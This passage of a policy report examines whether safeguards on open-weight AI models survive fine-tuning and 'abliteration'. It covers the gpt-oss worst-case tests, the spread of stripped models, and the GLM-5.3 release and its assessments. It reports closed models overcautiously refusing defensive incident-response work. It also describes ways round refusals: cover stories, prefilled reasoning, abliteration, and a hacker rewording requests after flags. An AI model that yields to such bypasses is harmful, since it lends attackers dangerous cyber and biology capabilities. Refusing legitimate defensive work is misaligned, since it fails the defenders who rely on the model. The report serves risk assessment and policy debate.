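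O'Brien and colleagues already had such a collection in the 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP. Creating the WMDP data and tests had cost more than $200,000, even though the material is a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The researchers therefore expect data, not computing, to be the main obstacle for an attacker, but they did not test how much data an attacker would need.

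The filtered models still performed well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring if Adam Hadley is right that the danger lies in the long conversation around the facts rather than in the facts themselves.

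Filtering also requires that the dangerous knowledge be a body of facts that developers can separate from the rest. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the research so far that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It has done little to produce durable refusals or prevent toxic language, neither of which depends on specialist knowledge. They leave open whether it can work for skills such as hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones. A developer who removed everything that helps a model break into software would probably also remove much of what helps it write and defend software.

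The evidence for filtering comes mainly from small models. Those in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss, a much larger open-weight model, were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The result shows that "filtering" can refer to very different measures, but it does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is a much milder step than removing a subject.

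Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at best make removal sufficiently burdensome.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and the other in hacking.

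Testing only the released version of a model can give a misleading picture of what it can do after fine-tuning. On a biology test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues combined the durability and marginal-risk arguments by assuming that attackers would remove the refusals and asking whether the resulting model would be more dangerous than the models already available to them. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the company's closed o3 model on all but one, where it scored one point higher. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests another open model already came close to the released gpt-oss. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned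 version performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

The hacking version improved little and remained behind o3. Removing refusals did not help because the released gpt-oss had not refused hacking tasks. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues judged that release would add little risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

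The comparisons are biased in two opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. For biology, however, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, assuming that attackers could get around o3's safeguards. If those safeguards stop some attackers, gpt-oss gives them a new ability that the comparison does not count.

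Their conclusion also applies only to the models of mid-2025. OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" capability threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. But OpenAI had already begun to treat a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as if it had crossed that threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually cross it. Because small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, they asked developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

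### The safety gap and the EU's code

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI coined the term "safety gap" for what this kind of testing measures, the difference between the dangerous abilities a model shows with its safeguards and without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues published software for measuring it with their July 2025 paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, and reported that the gap grew with model size. This is probably because larger models have more dangerous abilities for their refusals to hold back. If so, the same cheap edit gives attackers access to more dangerous abilities each time developers release a larger model. The researchers found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were testing their models thoroughly with the safeguards removed, and noted that Meta generally published no figures on the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

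The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, directly covers the durability of safeguards. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account how they release the model. It doesn't specify how many training steps or how expensive an attack a safeguard must withstand, but on a strict reading, none of the defences in TamperBench would qualify.

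The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and other companies must show this another way. Mistral signed it, while Meta declined. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

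## Stripped models in wide use and the GLM-5.3 release, 2026

While some developers were trying to build lasting safeguards, removing refusals went from a laboratory result to common practice. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). By 23 September, 8,159 models on the site carried the word "abliterated", according to Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (2026).

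Free software that automates the edit has made this much easier. The Financial Times used one such program to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Working with Alice, an AI security company, the Financial Times found that stripped models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child sexual exploitation. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program, said people had used it to make more than 3,500 stripped models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

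Counts like these measure how available stripped models are, not how much harm they cause. One person can publish several versions of the same model, and one user can download a file many times. Security testers and police trainers also have uses for stripped models. Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer. NPR described a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's program to someone planning scam calls. These cases show that some would-be attackers know about stripped models, but not that the models helped them.

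Google told the Financial Times that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluated its own models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently mitigate that risk. GitHub, which hosts the program's code, said it bans material that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community.

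Nobody on Google's or Meta's side argued that the refusals would withstand attempts to remove them. Both companies relied on checks before release, which address the problem only if they cover what a model can do once its refusals are removed.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Llama 3.3 was an old model by then, and the stakes were higher with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China). The model's main strength was hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

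Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. Z.ai warned that the model was so capable that only selected security partners would get access for the first two weeks, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards before releasing the weights. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It presented the release as a benefit to defenders, but acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used the model once the weights were public.

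The two weeks ended on 28 August. On Monday 31 August, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, named after the technique, began selling access to a stripped version. Gizmodo reported that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no". According to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), it runs the model itself and does not offer the altered weights for download. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* that the company's models still do not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

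The startup argues that defenders have to reproduce attacks to prepare for them, and that ordinary models refuse to help. One of its founders said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Customers can add their own moderation, but the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that a US company was commercialising dangerous abilities without any regulation.

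A company that runs a stripped model for others removes the main practical obstacle to using a model of this size, the need for data-centre hardware. The company can check who its customers are, record what they do and close their accounts. Unless it uses these controls, its service makes misuse easier.

### What the assessments found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best US models. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US model scored 100%.

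Anthropic's report followed on 29 September and placed GLM-5.3 much closer to the leading models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures from both assessments. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero.

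The two assessments conflict less than their scores make it seem. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best US score, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was announced in April. If GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview in mid-August, it was about four months behind, which is also CAISI's estimate.

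Anthropic's researchers also tested the model on more realistic tasks. One of them had GLM-5.3 work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

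Anthropic tested how easily an attacker could get GLM-5.3 to cooperate by trying three ways around its refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. A cover story about an authorised security exercise worked on the unaltered model 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, as though it had already agreed, worked 92% of the time. After abliteration, the model complied in every trial. Fasano and colleagues give a range of 64% to 100% for how often attackers could bypass the safeguards, but only the 100% figure comes from a stripped model.

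The last two figures differ by only four trials, so abliteration added little to what an attacker could achieve by controlling how the model ran. A safeguard would therefore have had to withstand both changes to the weights and attackers who left the weights alone but manipulated the model's reasoning as it ran. Anthropic's own service does not allow that manipulation.

Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove the refusals, at a cost of roughly $4,400. It estimated that a practised team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The science results are limited evidence that the model kept its abilities, since it might have become worse at hacking without scoring lower on them.

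The price is far above the $5 that Arditi and colleagues reported for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024, but it would deter few serious attackers. Most would not have to pay it, because other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. However, only the cover story tested Claude's refusals, because outsiders cannot access Claude's weights or write its reasoning for it. The attacks failed because of both Claude's training and the controls around it.

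Later tests supported the view that GLM-5.3 was a marked advance for open models. Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment that rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). All these tests took place in controlled settings and did not measure how many real attacks the release made possible.

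### What a two-week hold could do

Z.ai's hold was a brief form of staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as its developer establishes that it is safe. Many experts favour this approach, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The hold let Z.ai's partners use the model to look for flaws before attackers could, and gave everyone else notice that the weights would be released.

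Two weeks is very little time for maintainers to fix what the partners found, let alone for the public to install the fixes. By then, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders for about four months, and those defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas Z.ai's restriction ended after two weeks.

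The hold could do much less to protect the refusals. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can impose the screening and monitoring only on its own service, and anyone who has the weights can undo the training. CAISI had made the same point about GLM-5.2 in July. It found that the model seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that such safeguards "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are (NIST, 2026).

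More time could have helped if Z.ai had used it to strip the model itself and see what remained, and had been willing to withhold the weights. More of the same testing would not have solved this. Vonk notes that Anthropic's complaint that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" leaves out the hold. But both accounts can be true, since Z.ai did add refusals and they proved easy to remove.

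### The arguments after the release

Anthropic argues that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, although Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since it sells access to closed models that Z.ai undercuts on price, and it ends its report by asking governments to test future GLM models. Readers have good reason to be wary of its framing but less reason to doubt its main findings, because CAISI and Irregular also found the model unusually capable and a startup was openly selling a stripped version.

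Supporters of open models can have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants the US to develop more open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that many people would run them on.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wants the US to keep building leading open models, had argued against alarm in April in the Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Lambert estimated that running a model on the scale of Mythos might take about 100 high-end GPUs and cost $10,000 a day, which means far fewer people could run such a model than download it. Lambert argued that earlier fears about open versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed, and that a national ban would only give other countries more influence over the technology. But Lambert accepted that hacking might be a red line for open release, and wanted closer monitoring of that ability.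 In October, after the GLM-5.3 release, Lambert also noted that there was little public evidence of serious attacks.

The argument from running costs has weakened since April. It is based on the cost of a whole installation, which a company can spread over many customers. Anthropic's $20.40 exploit gives a better idea of what one attack might cost. The startup that sells stripped GLM-5.3 launched a cheaper version in October, in the same week that website operators were racing to fix two serious flaws in PHP (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*).

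Lambert had also welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models match the abilities of closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute later measured a gap of only 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The point about evidence has held up better. People who say that stripped models are already causing serious damage still have to show it, although attacks may go unreported and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used.

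Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks arguing over access is largely a waste of effort. His main example in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) is a not very skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and each time the hacker got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concludes that a model cannot tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on hardening their own and private companies' systems. Uren does not sell AI models, though the newsletter carries sponsored interviews.

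The case weakens Anthropic's comparison, because an older Claude model repeatedly accepted the kind of cover story that the company says its safeguarded models now refuse. Although defenders cannot win outright, delaying the release of the most capable models may still be worthwhile because it gives them more time to harden systems, a process that Uren acknowledges takes time.

A month later, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Uren opposed an outright US ban on foreign open models and gave a good example of the harm it would do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the closed models that Hugging Face tried to use for its investigation refused to process the attack data. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. Overly broad refusals can therefore hurt defenders, though Hugging Face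 only needed an open model that would do this work, not one that refuses nothing.

Weidmann's objection is more about power than security. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable for AI to discuss, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". He regards a model as a tool like a search engine. He wrote the removal program, so he has a stake in its reputation and continued use. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute shares the worry about concentrated power and calls it the clearest argument for open models. This worry supports letting people run and adapt models, and perhaps removing refusals on disputed subjects. It is a much weaker reason to remove refusals about nerve agents, because few people think those merely reflect a company's preferences.

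Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism supports publishing weights, but he proposes that any developer releasing a highly capable model first try to strip its refusals and publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is dangerous without them, he says, the developer should restrict or abandon the release. Hadley says he knows of no major open-weight release that has published such a test. OpenAI's gpt-oss study came close, although it removed the refusals by further training instead of abliteration. Hadley's organisation runs a safety benchmark and would benefit if such testing became standard, but the test costs little compared with building a model. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on stripping GLM-5.3, and Z.ai could have done the same during its two weeks.

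### Choices for governments and hosts

US policy in 2026 has focused more on closed models. In August the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which leading developers submit new models for security checks before release. It does not cover open-source models, according to 商傳媒, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, open models should get more attention than closed ones, because an open release cannot be undone. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the hold ended, too late to affect the release. Extending the framework to open weights would not have bound Z.ai, because the framework is voluntary and the company is Chinese.

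US officials and lawmakers have also raised concerns about Chinese open models that are largely unrelated to refusals. In July, officials threatened sanctions over what they described as the large-scale copying of US models' abilities. The Record reported that on 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called US companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That restriction might protect the government from a supplier it distrusts, but an attacker could still download the models.

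Hosting sites can act faster than governments, but they have been inconsistent. Hugging Face removed one stripped version of GLM-5.3 and left others up, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer on 11 November. Removing a file makes it harder to find but does not affect copies people already have. Weidmann is also preparing to keep his program available if the large platforms remove abliterated models. A strict rule against stripped models would also cover versions that security testers use legitimately.

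Hadley wants to extend responsibility to companies that run models for others and have them vet customers who use stripped models at scale. This would achieve little with small models, because anyone can run them at home. It could do more with GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware, so most people who want a stripped copy have to rent machines or buy access from a company that could ask who they are.
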